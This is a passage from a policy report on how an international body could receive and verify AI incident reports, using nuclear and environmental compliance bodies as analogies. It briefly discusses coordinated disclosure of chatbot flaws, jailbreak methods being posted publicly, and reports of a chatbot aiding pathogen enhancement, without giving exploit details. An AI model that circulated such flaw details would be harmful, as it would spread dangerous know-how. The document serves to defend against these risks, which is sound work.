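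Those enemies had an interest in being believed. The opposition group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, and the armed movement behind it was then on the US list of terrorist organisations. The group said its information came from its own network inside Iran, but some experts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied it. A report that appears to come from a third party may therefore come from a state that wants to hide its role. In 2015, the same group said it had found another hidden site near Tehran, but independent analysts soon traced its photograph of a supposedly radiation-proof door to an Iranian company's advertising.

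Official sources can be just as unreliable. In early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared the names, dates and letterheads with other records and concluded within weeks that the documents were not authentic. A comparable source for AI incidents might be a company that reports a rival's chatbot. The company's motive is a reason to check the claim carefully but not to dismiss it, since a very partisan source in 2002 was right about what mattered.

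### The Aarhus Convention, where anyone can complain

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in much of Europe and Central Asia the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over environmental matters. According to LexisNexis's guidance for lawyers, Article 15 requires governments to review each other's compliance in a "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" way and to let the public take part. In 2002, the governments set up a Compliance Committee whose members serve as independent experts.

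Any person or organisation can send this committee a "communication", its term for a complaint, about a country that has joined. The sender doesn't have to be a victim. The communication must be in writing and come with supporting information, and the committee has to consider it unless it is:

- anonymous
- an abuse of the right to complain
- manifestly unreasonable
- incompatible with the convention or the committee's rules

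The committee does not accept anonymous complaints, but it can keep a complainant's name confidential if the person fears punishment or harassment.

Complainants don't always have to go through the national courts first. The committee should "take into account" any domestic remedy, unless that remedy would take unreasonably long or would obviously not put things right. The UN's human rights committees normally require complainants to try domestic remedies before they will admit a complaint. This committee has more discretion, so a group that skipped an appeal can explain why, though it should still expect questions about what it tried.

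If a communication is admissible, the government has up to five months to respond. The committee can hold a hearing, ask for documents and consult experts, but it needs the government's consent to gather information inside the country. This restriction matters less than it might because most complaints concern laws, permits, court judgments and public consultations, which produce documents the committee can read in Geneva.

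Outsiders use the procedure often. Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges* (2026) describes a new complaint about a Scottish electricity substation, numbered 230 in a series that began in 2004. Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* (2026) reports that the committee has found 35% of the public's complaints inadmissible or closed them without findings. Before filing a complaint, a group can use Schneider and Andrusevych's *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025*, which arranges the findings by article and country, to check how similar complaints fared.

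The committee can find that a country has broken the rules, but the finding carries full weight only if the Meeting of the Parties, the governments' regular conference, endorses it. Governments usually do endorse findings, but they have made exceptions for powerful members. In 2017, they postponed a decision on a finding against the European Union, which had objected to it. The case began in 2008, when the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that the EU's courts were almost closed to organisations like itself. The complaint eventually led the EU to amend its law in 2021.

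In November 2025, the Meeting of the Parties similarly postponed its decision on the United Kingdom's cases. The committee had adopted findings on the British law for leaving the EU only the month before, on a complaint dating from 2017. According to the Council of the EU, the EU and its member states argued that governments had not had time to assess several late and complex findings, and proposed postponing them all to a special meeting in 2026. The Meeting of the Parties did not postpone the others.

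In April 2026, the committee nevertheless asked the UK for a plan to comply. The UK replied that providing one would not be appropriate because governments had not endorsed the draft decision. This argument has worked so far, but Landmark Chambers, some of whose barristers have represented the UK before the committee, doubts that it will survive the next meeting.

Endorsement doesn't guarantee compliance either. No5 (2026), another group of barristers, points out that the UK has still not fixed problems, first raised in 2013, with the cost of bringing environmental nuisance cases. Governments recorded the failure at their meetings in 2017 and 2021. A European Commission proposal shows that a 2015 complaint about the EU was also still on the agenda in November 2025.

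Part of the delay is due to a shortage of money. EEB's *Aarhus Convention* (2026), by a network of European environmental groups, describes the committee as a team of volunteer legal experts with a record number of cases. When governments discussed funding in summer 2026, most did not pay what they owed, let alone offer more. The committee has considered rejecting weak complaints more quickly, which would help, but probably not enough if the number of cases keeps rising.

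### The North American process, where governments vote

Canada, Mexico and the United States run a complaints process that is almost as easy to use, but their ministers decide whether anyone investigates. It began in 1994 alongside the NAFTA trade agreement and has continued under the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020. A person or organisation can tell the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC) that one of the three countries is failing to enforce its environmental laws effectively.

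The CEC's secretariat first checks whether the submission is eligible. The filer must be a national, permanent resident or organisation of one of the three countries, and must name the law in question and say whether they have contacted the authorities. The secretariat also considers whether the filer alleges harm, has pursued private remedies, and relies only on press reports. It may then ask the government for a response. If important factual questions remain, it recommends a factual record, which is a published account of the facts that draws no conclusion about whether the government broke its promise.

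The secretariat needs the Council's permission to start work on that record. The Council consists of the three countries' top environmental officials, so the country under scrutiny always has one of the three votes.

| Decision | Rule from 1994 | Rule since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a factual record | Two-thirds of the Council must vote for it | At least two members must instruct the secretariat to prepare it |
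| Publishing the finished record | Two-thirds of the Council must vote for it | The secretariat publishes it unless two members object |

The rule for starting an investigation has barely changed, because two-thirds of three members is two. The rule for publishing has changed more than it seems. The old and new rules give the same result if every member votes, but if members do nothing, the old rule kept the record secret and the new one makes it public.

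#### Blocked and narrowed cases

The CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), which the commission ordered from the Environmental Law Institute, reviews all 102 submissions to the end of 2021. The Council refused two of the 27 factual records that the secretariat recommended for submissions filed before 2007. For submissions filed between 2007 and 2018, it refused five of the ten it voted on. The five refusals concerned polar bears, salmon farms in British Columbia, toxic ponds from Alberta's oil sands, tourism in the Gulf of California and a Mexican forest. In the polar bear case, the Council said the government's response already contained enough information and called further fact-finding "duplicative, redundant".

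Still, the Council voted down only seven of the 70 submissions that ended without a factual record. The secretariat ended most of the others because it found them ineligible or thought the government had answered the main questions. Some of those decisions were surely right, since a process open to outsiders also lets in weak cases.

The Council has had more influence by narrowing the investigations it allowed. In 2001, four of the five recommendations before it alleged widespread failures of enforcement, and it cut each down to a few examples. It narrowed an inquiry into logging across British Columbia to a single logging road. In 2010, it limited a case about scores of endangered Canadian species to six of them, and the environmental law group Ecojustice withdrew its submission rather than be associated with the result. By custom, the government named in the complaint drafts the resolution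 that sets these limits.

Some officials defended the practice to the Environmental Law Institute's researchers, saying it stopped the secretariat from exceeding its authority and kept the process focused on specific lapses. They have a point, because an inquiry into a whole country's enforcement could go on for years. But narrowing also removes the evidence of a pattern, and a government can much more easily explain an isolated failure as a reasonable use of its discretion.

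#### Delay as a veto

A minister who doesn't want to vote against an investigation can just not vote. The CEC's guidelines normally give the Council 60 working days to decide but don't specify what happens if it misses that target. Seven recommendations were waiting for the Council on 28 November 2025, five of them for about two years or more, according to the CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters*, a later set of slides with the same title as the review. By then, the process had produced 29 factual records from 116 submissions.

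The oldest of the seven concerned the Tren Maya, a railway that Mexico built through the forests of the Yucatán peninsula. The secretariat had recommended a factual record in April 2023. The CEC said at the time that one purpose was to explain how environmental assessment works when a government divides a project into phases. Alicia Bárcena, Mexico's environment minister and a member of the Council, has since told the Mexican Congress that construction affected eight caverns and sinkholes, according to Mexico News Daily's *Maya Train caused damage to 8 cenotes, environment minister tells Congress* (2026).

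The United States has also benefited. In June 2022, the secretariat recommended a factual record on whether the country was protecting the North Atlantic right whale, of which fewer than 400 survive. The Council agreed unanimously, but not until January 2025 (CEC, 2025). A 1994 order by President Clinton directs the US government to support such recommendations "to the greatest extent practicable" but does not specify how quickly.

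Applying the newer publication rule to the start of investigations would solve much of this problem. If the secretariat had been able to begin an investigation unless two ministers objected within 60 days, all seven waiting cases would have moved forward or been publicly refused.

#### Checking what governments say

The secretariat has no inspectors and cannot compel a government to hand over documents. The Environmental Law Institute found that the secretariat generally had to rely on each country's freedom of information laws, even though the original agreement required governments to supply information on request.

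In a current case, San Diego Coastkeeper, a Californian environmental group, complained to the secretariat in January 2026 that Mexico was letting untreated sewage from Tijuana flow across the border. Excélsior's *Órgano del T-MEC pide investigar a México por contaminación en río Tijuana* reports that Mexico asked the secretariat to dismiss the case and claimed that much of the relevant information was confidential. Mexico supplied a public version of one document with almost everything blacked out.

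The secretariat noted that Mexico had provided no inspection reports or water-quality data to support its account. It treated this lack of evidence as a reason to continue, and on 9 November it recommended a factual record. The group can also take samples on its own side of the border, much as Sweden did in 1986. But the Council must still approve the record, and if it takes as long as it did in the right whale case, it will decide in mid-2029.

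### Filing, deciding and checking

| Arrangement | Can an outsider start a case? | Who decides whether it goes further? | How can the body check the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | No | The state that had the accident | It relies on what states report and measure |
| IAEA safeguards | Not formally, but the agency can use a tip from anyone | The agency, then its board of governments | Inspections, samples and records |
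| Aarhus Compliance Committee | Yes | The committee, then a meeting of governments | Documents and hearings, with visits only by consent |
| North American submissions | Yes, for people and organisations of the three countries | The secretariat, then a vote by ministers | Public records and what the government supplies |

The right to file a complaint is a poor predictor of whether or how soon an investigation follows. The Iranian exiles had no right to a reply from the IAEA, yet their press conference led to a visit to Natanz just over six months later. Groups in North America have a formal right to complain but can wait years for an investigation to be approved.

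Governments make the final decision in all four arrangements, but it matters a great deal at what stage they make it. The Aarhus committee had already held hearings and published its findings before governments postponed the decision on the UK, so campaigners and journalists could quote those findings. The North American Council votes before the facts are collected, so if it fails to vote, nobody collects them.

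The powers an international body needs to check a report depend on the incident. A committee with powers like those under the Aarhus Convention could probably check a report about a public chatbot, but checking one about a welfare ministry's internal system would require powers closer to the IAEA's inspection rights. Governments accepted IAEA inspections because they feared nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology in return. Few would agree to similar inspections of their benefits systems.

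## Designing the intake: who may report, what a report contains, how reporters are protected

Even without inspection powers, an international AI body could probably set its own rules on who may send it reports and what a report must contain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices. Wei and Heim drew these choices from a review of earlier research and used them to compare American reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column below adds what changes when the recipient is international.

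| Choice | Wei and Heim's options | With an international recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Learning is more realistic, because the body can rarely punish anyone |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The recipient answers to several governments, and any of them could be involved in an incident |
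| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Rights violations by states matter more |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazard in real use, near miss or harm | Little changes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary, unless states agree to a treaty |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Reporters may need to hide from a government as well as an employer |
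| Action after a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Mostly sharing and publication |

Designing an intake starts with its policy goal, which affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, since people hesitate to describe their own mistakes to an office that can fine them. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a rail version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be more willing.

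A hospital that misused an AI system, or an engineer who skipped a test, may want to know whether a regulator will see the report. The body should state this on the form. It matters less to outsiders, who mostly report other people's failures.

Wei and Heim studied domestic American systems and left out whistleblowing and security incidents, so their framework is least helpful on retaliation and dangerous information.

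### Who may file

The main argument for letting anyone file a report is that different people see different parts of a problem. Wei and Heim's longer version of the paper (2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Most reports came through one central system, but the study would have been less complete without the rest.

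An open form doesn't reach everyone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between an incident and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell somebody. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. Dramatic harm to a well-resourced English speaker is more likely to pass these filters. A body can correct some of this bias by accepting reports in many languages, taking voice messages and letting local organisations file on behalf of others.

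Accreditation would restrict filing to organisations that the body has approved. This would reduce the number of poor reports and let staff know whom they are dealing with. But if states controlled accreditation, they could filter reports by excluding the organisations that would file them. At the United Nations, a committee of 19 states recommends which civil society groups receive consultative status. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while India sent it repeated rounds of questions, until the UN's Economic and Social Council approved it in December 2022. The body's own staff should therefore decide which organisations to accredit and publish their criteria.

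It seems best to let anyone file a report and to give reports from accredited groups a faster first reading. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", who can lose that status if they send too many inaccurate notices.

A body that gives priority to reports from accredited groups needs to limit that priority. Suppose it receives 50 reports a week, 15 of them from accredited groups, and its staff can examine 20. If accredited groups always go first, staff can examine only five of the other 35 reports. If accredited groups start sending 20 a week, staff can examine none of the others. Reserving half the staff's capacity for everyone else would prevent this, though some accredited groups would have to wait. Staff should examine reports of immediate danger first, whoever sends them.

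### Whether to try a national authority first

The domestic remedies rule in UN human rights cases requires people to try national remedies first, so that a state has a chance to put things right before a committee judges it. A body that only collects warnings doesn't have the same reason to require this. If it did, it would also have to specify which state's remedies reporters must try. For the Kenyan group, that could be Kenya, Brazil or the United States.

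The simplest alternative is for the form to ask whether the reporter has contacted a national authority, without requiring it. The form can also ask when they did so and what happened. The body then sends the authority a copy of the report, unless the reporter gives a good reason not to. This brings in some cases that a local office could have settled in a week, and a few governments will resent hearing about a problem from abroad.

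Governments may still demand a national-first rule in return for their support. The American Convention on Human Rights, which has such a rule, waives it if domestic law offers no fair procedure, if someone has blocked the victim's access to remedies, or if a decision takes unreasonably long. An AI body would need somewhat wider exceptions:

- Danger: people could suffer serious harm before the authority is likely to act.
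- Futility: no authority has the power to examine the report, or the authority has refused it or failed to respond within 30 days.
- State involvement: the government ran or bought the system or has a stake in the company, or the authority answers to the minister responsible for the system.
- Retaliation: contacting the authority would put the reporter or a victim at risk.

A plausible explanation should be enough to use an exception. If the body required proof that going to the national authority would be futile, its staff would have to investigate the authority before they could look at the incident. The 30-day limit should also apply automatically, so that an authority can't block a report by staying silent, as ministers can in the North American environmental process.

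### What an outsider can know

An outsider may be unable to complete a form that works for a developer. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's 29 criteria for describing an incident. They started with 88 candidates from four existing frameworks, then kept ten that appeared in at least three of them and 19 others that added something useful.

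The seven mandatory criteria are a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. An outsider can try to answer all seven, and "public interest body or NGO" is one of the options for the submitter. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, so a report could meet the minimum without identifying the product. A body that wants to connect similar cases should ask everyone for those three and accept "unknown" as an answer. The framework allows this by letting other reporting schemes make more criteria mandatory.

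The criteria fall roughly into three groups, depending on who is likely to have the answer.

| Who can answer | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Usually an outsider | What happened, when and where; product name; type of harm; kinds of people affected; the system's task; supporting material |
| An outsider, often only as an estimate | Severity; number of people affected; the AI system's role; how widely people use it; how independently it acts; whether someone misused it |
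| Usually only the developer or deployer | Exact version; faults in the training data or model; interaction with other AI systems; steps taken to fix the problem |

Other templates are designed even more for companies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission asks for a product's EU database number, its serial or batch number and its software version. CSET's proposal includes technical documentation such as datasheets. Sidhu and colleagues' own template suits outsiders better. It lists "third party" among the reporter's possible roles, separates observed behaviour from suspected causes, and lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. An initial report receives a reference number so that later reports can add to it. The template also requires the reporter's surname and the model's version, but an international intake should make the surname optional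 and accept "unknown" for the version.

Reporters want short forms, but the people who process the reports want detail. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI incidents or flaws and found forms with between seven and 53 fields. Their own open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, requires six fields and offers up to 30. Its first questions are whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine which questions follow. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts on the design but haven't yet measured whether it produces more or better reports.

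They also found that only two of the 12 systems asked whether the reporter had already made the problem public or planned to soon. Recipients said this information was critical in deciding what to deal with first.

Here is how the local group in the invented welfare ministry case might fill in a short first report.

| Question | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ministry software stopped disability payments to eligible people | |
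| What happened | Payments to 61 people stopped after software marked them as fit for work. Medical certificates contradict this in 44 cases. | Known |
| Role of AI | Contributing factor. Letters mention an automated score, but an official may have approved each decision. | Estimated |
| First date | 3 March 2026, the date of the earliest letter | Estimated |
| Country | Country A | Known |
| System | "CareCheck", according to the letters | Name known; supplier and version unknown |
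| Harm and severity | Economic harm and a possible breach of rights. Nine people went without medicine, so this may be a serious incident. | Estimated |
| People affected | 61 documented cases. The ministry pays 4,200 fewer people than a year ago, for reasons it has not explained. | 61 known; total unknown |
| Evidence | 61 letters, 44 certificates and the ministry's tender notice, with names removed. A lawyer holds the originals. | Known |
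| Steps to reproduce | None. Only the ministry can run the system. | |
| National authority | Not contacted, because the regulator answers to the welfare minister | Known |
| Publicity | Not yet public. The group plans to publish on 1 February 2027. | Known |
| Reporter | Civil society group. Only intake staff may know its name. | Known |

The group doesn't claim 4,200 victims or guess at a fault in the model. If a former contractor later names the supplier, the group can add the name in a follow-up report.

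### Evidence that someone else can test

The welfare group can't rerun the ministry's software, but a person who finds a fault in a public product can explain how to repeat it. Security researchers have worked this way for about 30 years, telling the software company about a weakness, giving it time to fix the problem and then publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts the practice to machine-learning models, whose faults are often not security weaknesses.

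Longpre and colleagues, building on 2025 work by Longpre and others, define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on matters such as safety. If an international body accepts reports of flaws as well as incidents, it will learn about some problems before they hurt anyone, but it will also receive more complaints about products that are merely annoying.

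Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and from where. A chatbot may behave differently on its maker's website than inside another company's app. The reporter should also save the date, the full conversation and any session number that could help the developer find its own logs.

A chatbot's answers vary, so a report should contain more than one alarming answer. At a 2024 testing event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, participants received a description of what a model was meant to do and had to submit statistically valid reports of where it fell short. An independent panel settled disputes.

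The form should ask how many times the tester tried, including attempts that produced no dangerous answer, so that investigators can judge how many attempts they need to reproduce the problem. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot the same question in 60 new conversations and gets a dangerous answer in 12. The observed rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. If the true rate is 20%, an investigator who asks the question five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%.

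The same flaw can affect products from several developers. FLARE-AI lets a reporter send one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies, in a format their software can read. A new international body could become another recipient instead of building its own form. But FLARE-AI doesn't yet format reports for regulators, and its designers consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

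### Anonymous or confidential

The receiving body can accept reports anonymously, so that nobody there knows who the reporter is, or confidentially, so that a few staff know and promise not to tell. Anonymity protects reporters better against leaks and court orders, but staff can't ask follow-up questions unless the reporter returns to a secure inbox. Confidentiality makes it easier to check a reporter's background and arrange a call. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow anonymous reports.

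A body should offer both and explain the difference before anyone starts a report. It should also identify reporters by random case numbers. FLARE-AI's design instead uses hashes, which are codes calculated from a reporter's details. A simple hash of an email address is weak protection, because an employer can hash every employee's address and look for a match.

The body's legal form also affects how well it can protect reporters. Under a 1946 convention, the UN's archives are inviolable and the organisation is immune from legal process in member states, so a national court can't normally force it to hand over a reporter's name. An ordinary non-profit running the same inbox has no such immunity. Immunity doesn't stop staff from leaking names, so few people should have access to them, and the system should record every lookup.

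Documents can also identify their source, sometimes through hidden data. Before sharing a report, staff should show the reporter the edited version and ask whether anything in it would identify them.

### Laws that protect reporters

National whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to listed domestic recipients, and an international AI body is unlikely to be listed. The EU's whistleblower directive also focuses on reports to member states' authorities and EU institutions.

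| Law | Recipients it covers | A report to an international AI body |
|---|---|---|
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on fraud at listed companies | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Not listed |
| California's SB 53, for staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Not listed |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employers, legal advisers, officially "prescribed" persons, and others under stricter conditions | Possible, under the stricter conditions |
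| Australia's Corporations Act | Certain regulators and company insiders, lawyers, and sometimes journalists or members of parliament | Not listed |

The British law is the most flexible of these. It can protect a disclosure to almost anyone if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't seeking personal gain and acts reasonably. The worker must usually also have told the employer or a prescribed person already, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures. A tribunal decides whether the worker met the conditions only after the disclosure, so workers can't be sure they will be protected when they decide whether to report. A British minister can add a recipient to the prescribed list without a new Act of Parliament, so a new body should ask to be added early.

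Whether reporters are protected can also depend on what they report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a serious risk without breaking any law. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks, and ask whether the protection should extend to contractors. Wider coverage would make companies more accountable but cost them more to administer.

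These laws help employees and sometimes contractors, but rarely outside researchers. Some AI companies' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that reveals flaws, so a researcher who reports a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith safety research. An international body can't grant one, because it has no control over national courts. It could publish a list of companies that have made the promise, and tell researchers before they file whether the company concerned is on it.

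A treaty could go further, as the Aarhus Convention does by requiring governments to ensure that nobody is punished or harassed for using their rights under it. In 2022, its members elected a special rapporteur, Michel Forst, who can write to a government quickly when someone reports such treatment but, like the UN's rapporteurs, can't give orders.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

An employee who reports a flaw may have to reveal how a product works. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The Act doesn't mention foreign governments or international bodies. An American employee should therefore speak to a lawyer before reporting to an international body, and the body should help pay for that advice if it can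 afford to.

The body can also reduce the risk by asking for less information, since it seldom needs source code or training data to understand that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. An international body could reasonably make the same claim only if it kept the information equally secure.

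Sending classified documents abroad can be a serious crime, whatever they reveal. British law, for instance, doesn't protect a whistleblower who commits an offence by making the disclosure. The form should tell people not to send classified material, and staff need a written procedure for isolating any they receive by mistake. This rule will exclude some of the strongest evidence about military and intelligence systems. Journalists and affected communities may be able to supply unclassified evidence, but it won't fully replace what is excluded.

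### Taking dangerous reports safely

Some reports could cause harm if they leaked. Suppose a biologist finds that a chatbot gives useful help with making a pathogen more dangerous. If she pastes the conversation into an ordinary web form, she copies the instructions to a server, a backup and perhaps several inboxes.

One objection to open intake is that it would collect this kind of material and attract people who want to steal it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a target, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports on its own servers by default. But turning such reports away wouldn't make the information disappear. Researchers already post methods for getting around chatbots' safety rules on social media, partly because they can't find where to report them. A careful intake is safer than public posting, but less safe than telling one competent person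 and nobody else.

The body can lower the risk by separating the warning from the dangerous details:

1. The public form asks for the product, the general type of danger and how urgent it is. It tells the reporter not to include instructions, computer code for an attack or the exact questions that produced the answer.
2. A specialist contacts the reporter and decides who needs to see the evidence. That might be two people at the body, a national laboratory or the developer's security team.
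3. The reporter sends the evidence through an encrypted channel, or shows it to the specialist without handing over a copy.
4. The body gives the developer a deadline to fix the problem and warns others who may have the same one.
5. It publishes a summary that describes the risk without explaining how to exploit it.

The biologist can include a hash of her saved file in the first report. If an investigator later calculates the same hash from the file, the file is almost certainly unchanged. The hash doesn't prove that the conversation was genuine.

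The fourth step works better for cyber risks than for biological ones. Once a company has fixed a software weakness and customers have installed the update, publishing the details does much less damage. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the company, while Google's Project Zero allows 90. Nobody can update a pathogen, so the biologist's details may need to stay secret even after the developer has changed the chatbot. If the model is free to download, the developer also can't recall the copies.

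Some material needs a separate submission route. When a FLARE-AI user indicates that a report involves child sexual abuse material, the tool stops the normal submission and directs the user to specialist authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Child-safety experts recommended sending the full evidence to those authorities and giving other recipients only a version without the illegal content. An AI body could handle biological details in much the same way if it first arranged for a qualified laboratory to receive them.

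These precautions slow the process and require the body to have secure equipment and specialists, who are scarce and expensive. People who use a flawed product remain at risk while the developer works on a fix, and the developer may ask for repeated extensions. A firm disclosure deadline helps, with exceptions only for details that would still be dangerous after a fix.

Restricting access to dangerous reports also means deciding who is left out. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 18% with 20. Having fewer recipients is safer, but a small group would probably consist of large developers and a few wealthy governments, while officials in Kenya might learn of the danger only from the published summary. The body could send every government a short warning on the same day, naming the product and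 the precautions to take, and share the method itself only with the few people who can fix the problem.

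## Checking reports, ranking them and hearing the state

Once a report has arrived safely, staff have to decide whether to believe it, how urgent it is and what to ask the government concerned. The number of reports makes this hard. In the invented year from earlier, an international body receives 10,000 reports, and only 100 of them matter. A quick first screen keeps 90% of the reports that matter and 5% of the others. A slower second check of the remaining reports, using different evidence, keeps 80% of those that matter and 5% of the others.

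| Stage | Reports that matter | Other reports | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the first screen | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After the second check | 72 | 25 | about 74% |

A small team could investigate the remaining 97 reports, but the body has lost 28 real cases, 10 at the screen and 18 at the check. Nobody has measured these rates for AI incidents, so the figures are only illustrative.

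The second check works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the screen's. If both are more likely to pass reports with a clear timeline and confident writing, a false report that passes the screen will probably pass the check too. If the check kept half of the false reports instead of 5%, only about 23% of the reports on the final list would matter.

A looser screen that kept 98% of the important reports and 15% of the others would catch eight more cases, but staff would have to check 1,583 reports instead of 585. Bommasani and colleagues recommend defining reportable events narrowly at first, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. A body can follow that advice when choosing what to investigate and still accept a wider range of reports, which it will need to spot patterns.

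An international body's screen should also ask reporters only to identify an incident worth investigating, because few outsiders can explain what caused one. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether a report should explain the cause as well.

Staff will find it hard to tell which important reports the screen has rejected. The screen rejects 9,415 reports, ten of which matter, so a random sample of 200 rejected reports has about an 80% chance of containing none of the ten. Staff would learn more about the screen's mistakes by planting test reports with known answers. Rejected reports should also stay searchable so that staff can reconsider them if a similar case arrives later.

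Language models could screen reports cheaply, but they may rate severity differently from people. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which models and people disagreed on 20% of severity ratings, and calls that too much disagreement for decisions about escalation. Newer models may do better. For now, it seems safest to use software to translate reports and group duplicates, and to make a person responsible for each rejection.

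### False, coordinated and AI-generated reports

Suppose a hostile campaign adds 10,000 AI-written reports to the same year's total, and 30% of them pass the screen. Staff now have 3,585 reports to check instead of 585. If they still have time for only 585 and choose them at random, they will examine about 15 of the 90 important reports and confirm 12, down from 72. Even if the second check catches nearly every false report, the campaign does this damage by using up the staff's time.

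Software developers already have to deal with false reports. The team behind curl, a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026 after AI-written accounts of imaginary flaws wasted much of its time. An incident body wouldn't offer rewards, so it would attract fewer people looking for money, but a government or company could still flood it with false reports for political or commercial reasons.

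Coordinated reports aren't necessarily dishonest. If a parents' group asks 500 members to send the same letter about a chatbot, the letters might describe one real case or several hundred. Staff should count separate incidents and sources of evidence, not letters. They should also guard against their own bias, since Gomez and colleagues note that people who curate incident reports can be too ready to believe weak allegations against companies they dislike.

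The best defence against false reports is probably to rank reports by evidence that is hard to fake, such as a test that staff can repeat, a file exported from the user's account or a witness who will speak by phone. Asking for such evidence also discourages some honest reporters, especially frightened ones. The body could therefore let a report through if it has any one of these kinds of evidence, and help people who have none yet.

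### Checking without the power to compel

An international body that can't demand a company's logs or enter a ministry has to rely on what people can observe from outside or choose to share. With a public chatbot, staff can first try to reproduce the reported behaviour. They would open new accounts, use the same language and age settings as the reporter, and save every answer. Reproducing the behaviour confirms what the chatbot does but doesn't show that it hurt anyone. A failed test is weaker evidence because the developer may have changed the chatbot since the incident, so staff should run the test as soon as the report arrives and before they contact the company.

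People who suffered harm may be able to get better records than their own screenshots. Brazil's data protection law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has 15 days to answer in full. The families in the companion chatbot case could ask for the teenagers' conversations and pass them on, which would also let staff check that nobody had edited the originals. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries. One suggestion was that the public should press companies to release chat histories after cases of self-harm or suicide.

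An organisation that an AI agent has attacked can supply its server logs, which show what the agent did on its servers but not why. The companies involved may not know the cause either. The Future Society points out that contracts often prevent developers and deployers from seeing each other's data. Neither can then tell whether the fault began in the underlying model, in later changes to it or in the finished product.

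Independent evaluators can repeat a difficult test or judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The body should choose and pay them itself, so that they don't depend on the company being examined. They may still struggle to get access. Connecticut, for example, has authorised a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which a state department can approve up to five organisations to assess AI models. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), developers will take part voluntarily, and the evaluators will have no power to demand access from those who decline.

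AI safety institutes have expertise and, in some cases, early access to models, but they may be reluctant to help build a case against a developer. According to The Future Society's report, companies give them this access voluntarily, and enforcement work would damage the relationship. An institute might be more willing to confirm a technical finding, such as whether a particular request produces dangerous advice, without saying who is to blame.

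Someone else may already have investigated the incident. In the recorded AI incidents that *What Comes After Harm* (2025) examined, regulators and other government bodies led 220 investigations, the media 77 and AI companies 72. The results don't always become public. The EU AI Act makes providers of AI systems investigate serious incidents, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it doesn't specifically require them to report what they find. Developers also may not use the best methods for establishing causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). An international body can still ask for the results and, if a company refuses, publish that fact.

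Reports from other countries are useful if they are independent. In the example above, a report has a 15% chance of mattering after the first screen. If a matching report from another country is eight times as likely to appear when the incident is real as when it isn't, that chance rises to about 59%. If both reports copied the same social media post, the chance stays at 15%.

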